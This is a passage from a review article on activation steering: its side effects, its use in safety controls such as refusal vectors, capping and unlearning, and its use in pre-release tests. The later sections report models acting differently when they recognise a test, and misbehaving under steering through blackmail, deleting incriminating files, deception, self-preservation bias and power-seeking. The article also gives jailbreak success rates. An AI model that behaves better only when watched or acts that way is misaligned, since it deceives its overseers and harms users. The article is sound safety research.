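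The pattern could arise because many of the steering vectors share a component. It could also come from the replies themselves, because a model that volunteers more advice will tend to give more examples, even if the two features don't overlap inside the model. Reply length explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, but length is only part of how elaborate a reply is.

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the side effects from the cosine similarity between steering vectors. For behaviours left out of the fitting, this explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Whitening, which gives less weight to heavily used directions, was the best variant for the Gemma models. It raised the variation explained from 6% to about 21% in the smaller Gemma model and from 1% to 23% in the larger one, but lowered it slightly in Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues'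 formula gives heavily used directions more weight, so the Gemma results are another reason to question it, although predicting side effects between behaviours is a different task from predicting lost accuracy.

### Opposite effects in the two directions

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect of A on B as of B on A. But in 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs, so any symmetric measure has to get one of them wrong. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

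Such asymmetry is still compatible with linear overlap, because a model can represent a behaviour along one direction and read it along another. Suppose that engineers steer behaviours A and B with the vectors v_A and v_B, and later layers read them along r_A and r_B:

v_A = (1, 0), r_A = (0.8, −0.6)

v_B = (0, 1), r_B = (0.6, 0.8)

Steering behaviour A or behaviour B raises that behaviour's own readout by 0.8. Steering A also raises B's readout by 0.6, whereas steering B lowers A's readout by 0.6. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero, which would predict no side effects.

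Ong and colleagues' forecasting method separates these two kinds of direction. Using only unsteered text, they trained a linear map W to predict activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also trained a linear probe r for each behaviour, which estimates the behaviour's score from the later activations. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

r_j·(Wv_i)

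Among the 10% of side effects that the method forecast to be largest, it predicted the sign correctly in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common sign was correct in 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity was correct in 66% to 75% of cases in a comparable test, and the difference between it and the method was too small to distinguish from chance. The method was better at ranking the side effects. Its forecast rankings had correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

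Much of the remaining error came from the probes. When the researchers measured how steering changed the later activations, the ordinary probes' predictions had correlations of only 0.33 to 0.45 with the side effects. Fitting new readout directions to the measured side effects of other steering vectors raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. The directions that identify a behaviour in ordinary text therefore seem to differ from those that determine how steering affects it. A linear readout can predict side effects fairly well, but finding the right directions required steering the model first.

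The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour the researchers measured than on which one they steered. The measured behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variation, while the steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours evidently change easily under many different vectors, and comparing pairs of vectors would not reveal this.

All these results concern behaviours scored by a model, not factual accuracy. Ong and colleagues also limited the steering strength to avoid broken text, so they did not study the range in which exam scores usually collapse. In Gemma 3 4B, the push was at most 6% of the average activation length. With a typical random overlap of 1/64, it would shift an unrelated readout by about 0.1% of that length. Chance overlap is unlikely to explain most of the side effects at these strengths, and related features and mixed steering vectors are more plausible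 causes.

### Crowded features need a smaller push

Overlap can also strengthen the intended effect of steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) amplified single sparse-autoencoder features linked to refusal and recorded the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They measured how crowded each feature was by averaging its cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the autoencoder's dictionary.

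Crowded features usually needed less steering strength. The correlation between crowding and required strength was strongest at a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, where it was −0.546. This is probably because steering one feature also activates its neighbours, which may promote the same behaviour. In that model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

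The relationship was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. It disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B and among the Qwen3 8B features that reached the threshold. The automatic refusal check also missed over 40% of refusals in a sample, although this would probably hide a real relationship more often than create a false one.

Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and crowding could either increase or reduce them. Steering a crowded feature disturbs its neighbours more per unit of strength, but it also takes less strength. For example, if a crowded feature overlaps with its neighbours by 0.3 and needs a strength of 2, steering it shifts them by 0.6. If an isolated feature has an overlap of 0.1 and needs a strength of 5, steering it shifts its neighbours by 0.5. If steering strength itself causes most of the damage, steering isolated features should lower exam accuracy more for the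 same change in refusals.

### What random vectors can and cannot show

Researchers often check a steering vector by comparing it with random vectors of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), for example, a vector for using analogies raised one rating of Gemma 2 9B's replies from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it unchanged. This shows that the intended effect depends on the vector's direction, but it doesn't show that damage to unrelated knowledge does too.

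Ong and colleagues used random vectors as a control for side effects. These vectors changed the behaviour scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. However, this check covered only six combinations of vector and behaviour with one random seed, so it is much less extensive than the main experiment.

Random vectors can have larger effects in other settings. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replaced the fixed steering strength with one that depends on the current activation:

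h′ = h + (c·h + b)d

They learned c and b from ten example answers per task and applied a separate push at every layer. On several tasks, this produced the intended behaviour even when d was random, although directions taken from the model usually worked better. The size of each push changes with h, so unlike a fixed push, it carries information about the input. Many such pushes can be useful together even if each direction is meaningless alone. Whether a random direction is harmless therefore depends on the steering method.

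### When rival vectors do the same thing

A vector can outperform random vectors without having any effect specific to its target. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a stricter control, the competing-target test. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between the model's activations when prompted to use that framework and when prompted only to give a decision with reasons.

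They steered three models and had another model score how fully each reply applied each framework, from 0 to 1. If K(v) and U(v) are the Kantian and utilitarian scores under vector v, the specificity of the pair is

½[K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

This difference is zero if the vectors are interchangeable and positive if each vector promotes its own framework more than the rival vector does. Before the main test, Xu and Sun set 1/12 as the smallest useful difference.

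Asking for a framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered its rival's, changing the gap between them by three-quarters of a point to a full point. The steering vectors instead changed both scores in nearly the same way, and specificity was significantly below 1/12 in every condition of the main experiment. At the higher strength, the rival vectors produced word-for-word identical replies in a twentieth to a third of cases, depending on the model. Some of these replies also matched the unsteered one, but in Llama and OLMo nearly all of them differed from it, so both vectors had changed the reply in the same way.

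The two vectors shared most of their content, which amounted to a request to apply some ethical framework. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished it from the other. Only about a quarter of each vector's length therefore lies along the distinguishing direction, so an engineer has to push about four times as far with the full vector as with that direction alone to get the same effect. A mixed vector can cause damage through both its unwanted content and the extra length it needs.

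The problem affects some pairs of targets more than others. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared less of their content, and at twice their natural length they passed the test in all three models. The direction that separates the ethical frameworks also worked better on its own. Before larger pushes made the replies too poor, it achieved between a quarter and two-fifths of the separation that prompting did.

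Xu and Sun also found that random vectors scaled to the natural length of the framework vectors lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. A random control can thus have side effects of its own when the vector is long enough. Comparing two rival vectors built in the same way cancels most of these effects.

### Comparing the predictions

The table compares the results with three of the explanations for side effects. It leaves out redirected attention, which could produce any of these results depending on which tokens lose attention.

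| Test | Overlapping features | Mixed vectors | Off-distribution activations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Mostly small effects | No consistent unwanted content | Damage once the push is large | Little effect in mild tests, some drift with longer pushes |
| Constant length at the same alignment | No clear advantage | No clear advantage | Less damage, if abnormal length is the problem | Often more damage under strong steering |
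| Greater strength | Larger shifts | Larger shifts | Increasing damage | Accuracy falls |
| Effects of A on B and B on A | Can have opposite signs | Can have opposite signs | No specific prediction | Opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs significant both ways |
| Vectors for rival targets | Similar if the targets are related | Similar if they share unwanted content | No specific prediction | Nearly the same for ethics, different for tone |

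When steering is mild, the most directly supported explanation is that the steering vectors are mixed. The ethics vectors visibly contain a large component that their names do not describe, and a component shared by many vectors could also help explain Ong and colleagues' dominant pattern. Overlap between related features is also plausible. The experiments do not cleanly separate it from mixing, because both change a readout through its dot product with the steering vector.

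The length results count against the idea that a steered activation fails mainly because it is too long. They do not rule out off-distribution activations as the cause, since an activation of normal length can point in an abnormal direction. Ong and colleagues also limited steering strength, which excluded the conditions in which this explanation should matter most.

Researchers could test whether overlap predicts errors on multiple-choice factual questions. For each question, they could calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activation affects the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer. The dot product of this gradient with the steering vector predicts how fast the lead will shrink as steering gets stronger, and dividing the original lead by that rate predicts the strength at which the answer will flip. If these predictions held for vectors of equal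 length in many directions, overlap with the readouts for each question would explain the errors. If answers flipped much earlier than predicted, the later layers' nonlinear response would have to explain the difference.

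## What the side effects mean for safety controls

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so the downside of a safety control depends largely on how it affects requests it was never meant to change. Engineers can reduce these side effects by using the steering vector only during training, limiting the steering strength, or steering only when a request looks dangerous. Each approach can protect scores on general exams, but those exams tend to measure the remaining side effects poorly.

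### Constant steering against unwanted traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for building a steering vector from a trait's name and a short description. The method generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then takes the usual difference between the two sets of activations as the persona vector. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination, and tested the vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

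One aim of steering was to undo unwanted effects of fine-tuning. For example, training a model on wrong answers to maths questions made it evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. Subtracting the persona vector for a trait while the fine-tuned model ran reversed such changes but could also lower MMLU accuracy.

An engineer can also use a persona vector to monitor a model, by measuring how far the model's activations extend along the vector without changing them. In Anthropic's tests, the evil vector tended to become active before the model wrote an evil reply. Monitoring doesn't damage the model's knowledge, but it doesn't prevent the reply unless the engineer connects it to another control.

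### Steering during training

Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring that trait, then removes the vector. Anthropic loosely compares this to a vaccine.

As a simplified example, suppose a model fits its training examples best when its activations lie 3 units further along the evil direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce that shift. If an engineer instead adds a vector that produces the shift during training, fine-tuning has no error to correct in that direction, though it still changes the weights to fit everything else in the examples. When the engineer removes the vector after training, the model is about as evil as it was at the start.

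Steering only during training may spare knowledge because the finished model runs without a vector, so nothing displaces its activations when it answers an exam question. But the weights may adapt to the vector's side effects during training, and those adjustments remain after the vector is removed. The vector's size also matters, because if the engineer adds 5 units when fitting the examples requires only 3, the weights may learn to supply −2.

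Anthropic found little or no loss of MMLU accuracy, so any such leftovers were probably small. The method also kept most of the newly learned facts in the earlier experiment with Qwen. However, it works only against traits that the engineer anticipates, and only when training causes the change, so it doesn't help when a conversation leads a model out of character.

### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

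In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from changing character during conversations. They had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation in its default role minus the average for the other roles it fully adopted. In simulated conversations, all three models drifted away from the Assistant end of this axis when a user described emotional distress or pressed them about their own awareness. Requests for coding help moved them much less.

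Activation capping sets a floor under the activation's extent along this axis:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5, an activation that extends 7 units along the axis doesn't change, while one that extends 2 units gets a push of 3. The push is never larger than the shortfall, whereas constant steering adds the same amount to every token.

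The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded responses, which was close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses. Many ordinary responses must therefore fall slightly below the floor, so capping gives them a small push even when nothing has gone wrong. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The test of capping used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, in this case by telling the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, which would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working.

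Lu and colleagues report no loss of performance on four benchmarks, which were 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 1,000 school mathematics problems, a test of following instructions, and a test of emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. But the researchers chose the best setting by adding up the percentage changes across the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also chose it using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they reported results on, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new ones.

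Capping seems most likely to harm the model's ability to play a role on request, which none of the benchmarks tests. A novelist who wants a convincing villain needs the model to move away from the Assistant end, and requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that caused drift. In one case study, however, Qwen still adopted the role of an information broker under capping, while refusing the unethical requests or suggesting ethical alternatives. The researchers did not test frontier models or models trained to reason step by step.

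### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, make the push depend on the request. Their method, CAST, uses an ordinary steering vector v for the behaviour, such as refusal, and a condition vector c for the kind of request that should trigger it. To build a condition vector for harmful requests, they compared 4,050 harmful prompts with ordinary instructions. The rule is

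h′ = h + f·αv

where f is 1 if the activation is aligned closely enough with c and 0 otherwise. A search over layers and thresholds sets the cut-off. Once the condition is met, the model receives the vector for the rest of its reply.

When f is 0, the activation doesn't change, so the model gives its usual answer. In one example, a small Qwen model with a constant refusal vector declined to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition added, it answered, but the first country it named was the European Union, a mistake it would presumably have made without steering.

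CAST can preserve knowledge only if harmless questions don't trigger it. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on three models in *AlphaSteer*, and all three scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks. They attribute this to the trigger, which misclassified the problems as malicious prompts and made the models refuse. The same models still answered 76% to 94% of a set of safe questions designed to catch excessive refusal, so an engineer who checked only those questions would have missed the failure.

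Triggers have worked better elsewhere. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds the same trigger to four methods that steer Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness. With all four, MMLU accuracy returned to 61.6%, and accuracy in school mathematics came within 1.4 points of the unsteered model's. The trigger lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 to 4.5 points, but the score stayed above the unsteered level.

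Varying the strength of steering with the current activation can also reduce the damage. Without steering, two Llama models in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) averaged 70.7% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Steering them towards a single language or behaviour lowered the average to 68.1% with varying strength and 62.3% with constant strength. For combinations of targets, the averages were 63.9% and 41.6%. The difference for combinations matters for safety because a developer would probably want to run several controls at once.

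Steering with a poor trigger can do more damage than steering without one. *GAPS* (2026) reports that CAST kept Gemma 3 4B near its unsteered MMLU score over most of the range tested. In Qwen 3 1.7B, however, strong steering did more damage with CAST than without a trigger.

### What a trigger saves and what it costs

Applying a control only when a trigger fires can limit the loss of accuracy. Suppose constant steering lowers a model's accuracy by two percentage points, which adds 2,000 wrong answers over 100,000 questions. If a conditional control causes the same two-point loss only on the 1% of questions that trigger it, it adds 20 wrong answers, and overall accuracy falls by 0.02 points.

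In practice, triggers make mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, that constant steering stops all of them, and that a trigger catches 90% of them. The next table covers two kinds of steering. The mild kind lowers accuracy by two points, while the refusal vector makes the model decline every request it is applied to.

| Control | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests steered | Answers lost, mild push | Answers lost, refusal vector |
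|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 99,000 | 1,980 | 99,000 |
| Conditional, 1% false triggers | 100 | 990 | 20 | 990 |
| Conditional, 5% false triggers | 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,950 |

Mild steering loses far fewer answers when it is applied only after a trigger fires than when it is applied to every request, even if the trigger often fires by mistake. If the trigger applies a refusal vector instead, it loses more answers than mildly steering every request once the false-trigger rate exceeds 2%. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that even at a 1% false-trigger rate, more than half of all triggers are false (990 out of 1,890).

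The overall rate is also a poor guide to which users are affected. False triggers can cluster in one subject, as they did in mathematics, and a rate of 1% could mean that the model refuses every question about toxicology. The 100 missed requests also matter, but no test of knowledge would detect them.

### Null-space steering

Sheng and colleagues replace the trigger with a push that shrinks towards zero for harmless prompts. Their method, AlphaSteer, adapts the idea behind AlphaEdit, which kept edits away from directions that other facts use. The rule is

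h′ = h + λΔPh

The matrix P removes the part of an activation that lies along directions used by a sample of harmless prompts. The researchers then fit Δ to turn what remains of a malicious prompt's activation into the refusal vector.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the sampled harmless prompts all lie along (1, 0). P then keeps only the second number. If malicious prompts produce (1, 0.5), P leaves (0, 0.5), and Δ turns this into a full refusal vector. A harmless question at (1, 0) gets none of that vector, but one at (1, 0.1), slightly outside the sample, gets a fifth of it. The protection therefore depends on how well the sample covers the questions people ask. It is also approximate, for the same reason that AlphaEdit's protection is.

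The following table compares AlphaSteer with CAST and a constant refusal vector. The jailbreak column averages over seven kinds of attack.

| Model | Method | Jailbreaks refused | Safe questions answered | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Constant | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
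| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Constant | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |

AlphaSteer protected the models nearly as well as the constant vector did, with almost no side effects in these tests, although on Llama it stopped only 63% of jailbreaks written in a cipher. The main comparison covered mathematics, following instructions and safe questions but had no test of factual knowledge. The researchers also say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or reasoning models.

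In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods, including CAST and AlphaSteer, on jailbreaks that had worked on each model. For each jailbreak, they generated ten harmless prompts that resembled it. Five kept the structure of the harmful request but changed its purpose, and five reused its dangerous words in a harmless context. Steering could make a model wrongly refuse many of these prompts while barely changing its MMLU score.

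Overlap would predict this. A question about why chlorine gas is poisonous shares much of its content with a request for help making it, so their activations probably overlap too. A control that acts strongly on one will be hard to keep from affecting the other. Few MMLU questions are similar enough to jailbreaks to reveal this problem.

### Unlearning hazardous topics

Unlearning changes the weights, so that a model can no longer answer questions about a hazardous topic even when nobody is steering it. One method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), does this by disrupting activations. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. RMU trains the model to minimise

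‖h(hazardous) − cu‖² + β‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model under training, h₀ is the activation in the original model, u is a random direction, and c and β are constants. The first term moves the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so later layers get little information from them. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

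The model's overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, benign subjects close to the hazardous ones. An overall score can hide such a loss. Virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a 20-point drop there would lower the average across subjects by only about 0.35 points. The loss is also built into the weights, unlike a side effect of steering.

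Circuit breakers, a related technique, retrain a model so that its activations on harmful content turn away from their original directions. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers raised the share of jailbreaks that Llama refused from 48% to 84%, but its accuracy in school mathematics fell from 81% to 48%. Accuracy fell from 96% to 17% in Qwen and only from 79% to 73% in Gemma. The size of the drop evidently depends heavily on the model or on how the researchers configure the method.

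### Effects on other safety behaviour

A safety control can preserve knowledge and still weaken another safeguard. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this with five steering methods on three models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models towards harmful answers, away from hallucination or away from bias. They then tested the models on 17 datasets covering seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgement. They summarise the side effects as

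entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

taken over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring counts improvements as well as losses and gives large changes more weight. Changes of 1, 1 and 10 points, for example, give an entanglement of 5.8, although the average change is only 4.

Entanglement stayed below 2% for reasoning, which included expert-level science questions. It was consistently highest for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement, and some social behaviours got worse by as much as 76%. The figure for reasoning was low partly because the researchers normally filtered out directions that greatly changed the model's output on neutral instructions. Without this filter, overall entanglement often more than doubled.

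Conditional steering usually reduced entanglement but did not eliminate it. The method worked poorly against bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the harmless prompts the researchers used to set the threshold, so steering was applied too often. When they used it to make Llama 3.1 8B contradict its source text less often, the model became partly jailbroken, much more openly biased and less moral.

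The harmfulness experiments show that refusal is entangled with other behaviour. But they steered models towards harm, so they don't show what side effects a control that strengthens refusal would have.

Goyal and Daumé found that steering made models' safety less robust under changed conditions but largely preserved their general abilities. One exception was a learned vector that cut Qwen 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Two methods also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 7 or 8 points, but with 500 questions per test, those drops were not statistically significant. Tests of this size can therefore rule out a collapse in accuracy, but not a smaller loss that a developer would still care about.

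### Whether stronger models will resist

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the useful range of steering strengths may shrink as models improve. Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but not so strong that the model loses its abilities. More capable models may recover from stronger steering, until any steering strong enough to change their behaviour also damages their abilities.

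In a test of this, Gemma 3 models of several sizes had to say what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while being steered towards "owl". Five small coding problems measured the damage. Smaller models gave the wrong answer fairly easily, but the larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two further questions showed the same trend among the three smaller models.

The test used the simplest form of steering and very few questions, and making a model state a specific falsehood may be unusually hard. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make those facts harder to override without the model detecting the change. One commenter steered Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters with a different method and saw no clear limit as size increased.

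McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while amplifying an unrelated feature throughout the reply. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes went off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 replies, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies.

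The steered model seems to restart mostly in reaction to the text it has already written, so the restarts don't show that it detects the steering itself. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. However, steering continued after the restart, and the preceding on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement. Something else in the model must have helped it stay on topic.

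It is also unclear whether size is the cause. The 70B model differed from the others in training as well as size, and the researchers steered it at an earlier layer relative to its depth, which left more layers to counteract the steering. They also steered the models toward irrelevant topics, whereas a vector against sycophancy would not take a reply off topic and so might never prompt a restart.

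Models are more likely to resist steering when instructed to. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its replies without such an instruction, and in 31.7% when told to stop and return to the question after going off topic. McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could protect a model from attackers who tamper with its activations, but could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer.

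If models become more resistant to steering, engineers may have to steer more strongly to get the same effect. The damage grows faster than the steering strength, even when steering is weak. There would be less damage if the model cancelled the side effects along with the intended effect, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Use in deployed systems

There is little public evidence that developers use activation steering as a standing safety control in their products. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, and it kept mentioning the bridge when it wasn't relevant. Goodfire offered Auto Steer as a commercial tool, although its default setting reduced accuracy.

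The safety methods with the smallest measured side effects come from research on open models. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, describe putting activation capping into production as an open challenge. Developers have written more about steering models in tests before release, where a loss of accuracy doesn't directly affect users.

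## Steering inside pre-release safety tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. To estimate how much difference this makes, developers steer the model away from its internal representation of being tested and check whether it then behaves worse. But if steering also impairs the model's judgement, developers may mistake a side effect for hidden misbehaviour.

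### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has described such tests in several system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers 14 steering vectors. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt described an assistant being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described an assistant having a conversation. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token.

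The main test used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made these remarks less common. Subtracting some of them also led the model to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without steering.

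The effect was weaker in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero cases to one or a few, too few to rule out chance in most conditions. Misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering. Anthropic concludes that the model's behaviour improved during training partly because it got better at recognising tests and partly for other reasons.

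Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a more standardised procedure. The researchers built four vectors from contrasting prompts and subtracted them at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average activation length in the model's middle layer. They considered this roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or odd output negligible. They steered every layer, so the combined change could be much larger than a tenth of the average activation length.

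In automated audits, another model plays the user and looks for bad behaviour. Only steering with the contrast between testing and conversation clearly increased misbehaviour in these audits. Opus 4.6 mainly became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from a developer. Blackmail, research sabotage, sycophancy and helping to deceive users stayed near zero.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, steering at the same strength of 0.1 measurably degraded the output for every vector tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this confounds the results to some degree. All three vectors related to testing increased misbehaviour, including deception and the omission of important information, across 200 audit scenarios. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model's reasoning often identified a problem that its final answer left out or ignored. The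 model may have become less honest or worse at carrying its reasoning through to the answer.

Newer models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internals for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice. A judge model found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

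cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Reading activations can't show what the model would have done without the awareness. Steering is an attempt to find out, at the cost of possibly changing other things too.

### Why worse behaviour is hard to interpret

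If a model misbehaves more under steering, it may have been holding back before because it believed it was being tested. But steering may also have impaired its reasoning, or the vector may have encoded something else that affects behaviour, such as caution.

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files. When researchers subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, it deleted them without discussing the decision, though it usually discusses such decisions when it misbehaves unsteered. Anthropic suggests that steering may have led the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. The researchers excluded garbled transcripts from the analysis, but this would not remove readable ones in which the model's judgement had got worse.

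An impaired model can also look safer than it is. Blackmail takes several steps, and a confused model might fail to complete them. A low rate of misbehaviour under steering is therefore reassuring only if the model could still have carried out the harmful plan.

Low rates are also less reassuring if the model still recognises the test. Anthropic checked this in Opus 4.6's blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Steering nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but signs of unspoken awareness remained fairly common. Anthropic counted a transcript as aware if the oracle flagged any of 50 sampled tokens, which makes false alarms likely. If the oracle wrongly flagged 2% of tokens independently, 64% of transcripts would count as aware even if the model never recognised the test.

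The third explanation, a mixed vector, is hard to rule out by reading the prompts. Anthropic considered whether its vectors might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour and thought it unlikely, since the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct. However, a vector can also capture consistent differences between the paired prompts that nobody intended. For example, a feature for fake or suspicious content might also help a model recognise fraud in ordinary use. Subtracting it could make the model easier to fool in a test, although the released model would still have the feature.

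Anthropic similarly suggests that Opus 4.6 may detect misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and that it might do this with real users too. If so, steering would correctly show that test awareness affects behaviour but overstate how badly the model behaves in deployment.

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* gives a more direct example of mixing. It used a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts to push Qwen3.6-27B towards expecting a program rather than a person to grade its answers. A reader commenting on the post ran what they described as a rushed replication and found that the vector raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33. The reader then separated two parts of the vector and found opposing effects that testing only the whole vector would not have revealed. The part about who does the grading raised the score to 42, while the part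 about the grading criterion lowered it to 13.

### When unrelated vectors change the result

Researchers can check for general side effects by steering with vectors unrelated to testing. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the ten target features. These controls produced no misbehaviour in the main test, and they reduced remarks about testing by less than the target features did. This is good evidence that the increase in misbehaviour with the target features was not a general effect of adding a vector of that length. But the researchers did not standardise the lengths of the four vectors from prompt pairs, so the random features are a weaker control for those.

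For the two Opus models, the control vectors came from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. In Opus 4.6, they had much smaller effects than the testing-versus-conversation vector. In Opus 4.8, they changed behaviour in the same direction as the target vectors but by less, except that one reduced remarks about testing by a similar amount. Part of the target vectors' effect in Opus 4.8 therefore probably wasn't specific to testing.

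The UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 procedure on GLM-5, a model with public weights, using a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the work, reports that some unrelated vectors changed the blackmail rate about as much as the target vectors did. One came from a sentence about placing a book on the top shelf, and another came from a sentence about placing it on the bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top led to frequent remarks about testing and no blackmail.

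General impairment does not easily explain why the same vector had opposite effects. More likely, the shelf vector happened to overlap with something that mattered in the scenario. The institute's researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and in deployment, but they want more evidence.

The type of control may explain some of the disagreement. Vectors of random numbers had small effects in most of the side-effect research described earlier. A vector built from the difference between two unrelated sentences is a stricter control because it lies along directions the model uses. In the automated-grading replication, power-seeking was 24 with a random vector, close to the 19 without steering, but a vector from an unrelated sentence pair might have changed it more.

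Steering in the opposite direction provides another check. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed how often the model favoured its own survival. Increasing awareness lowered that rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, which is consistent with the model behaving better when it suspects a test. The suppression result is less informative because the unsteered model showed signs of awareness in only 0.8% of its answers, leaving little to suppress.

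### Emotions or situations

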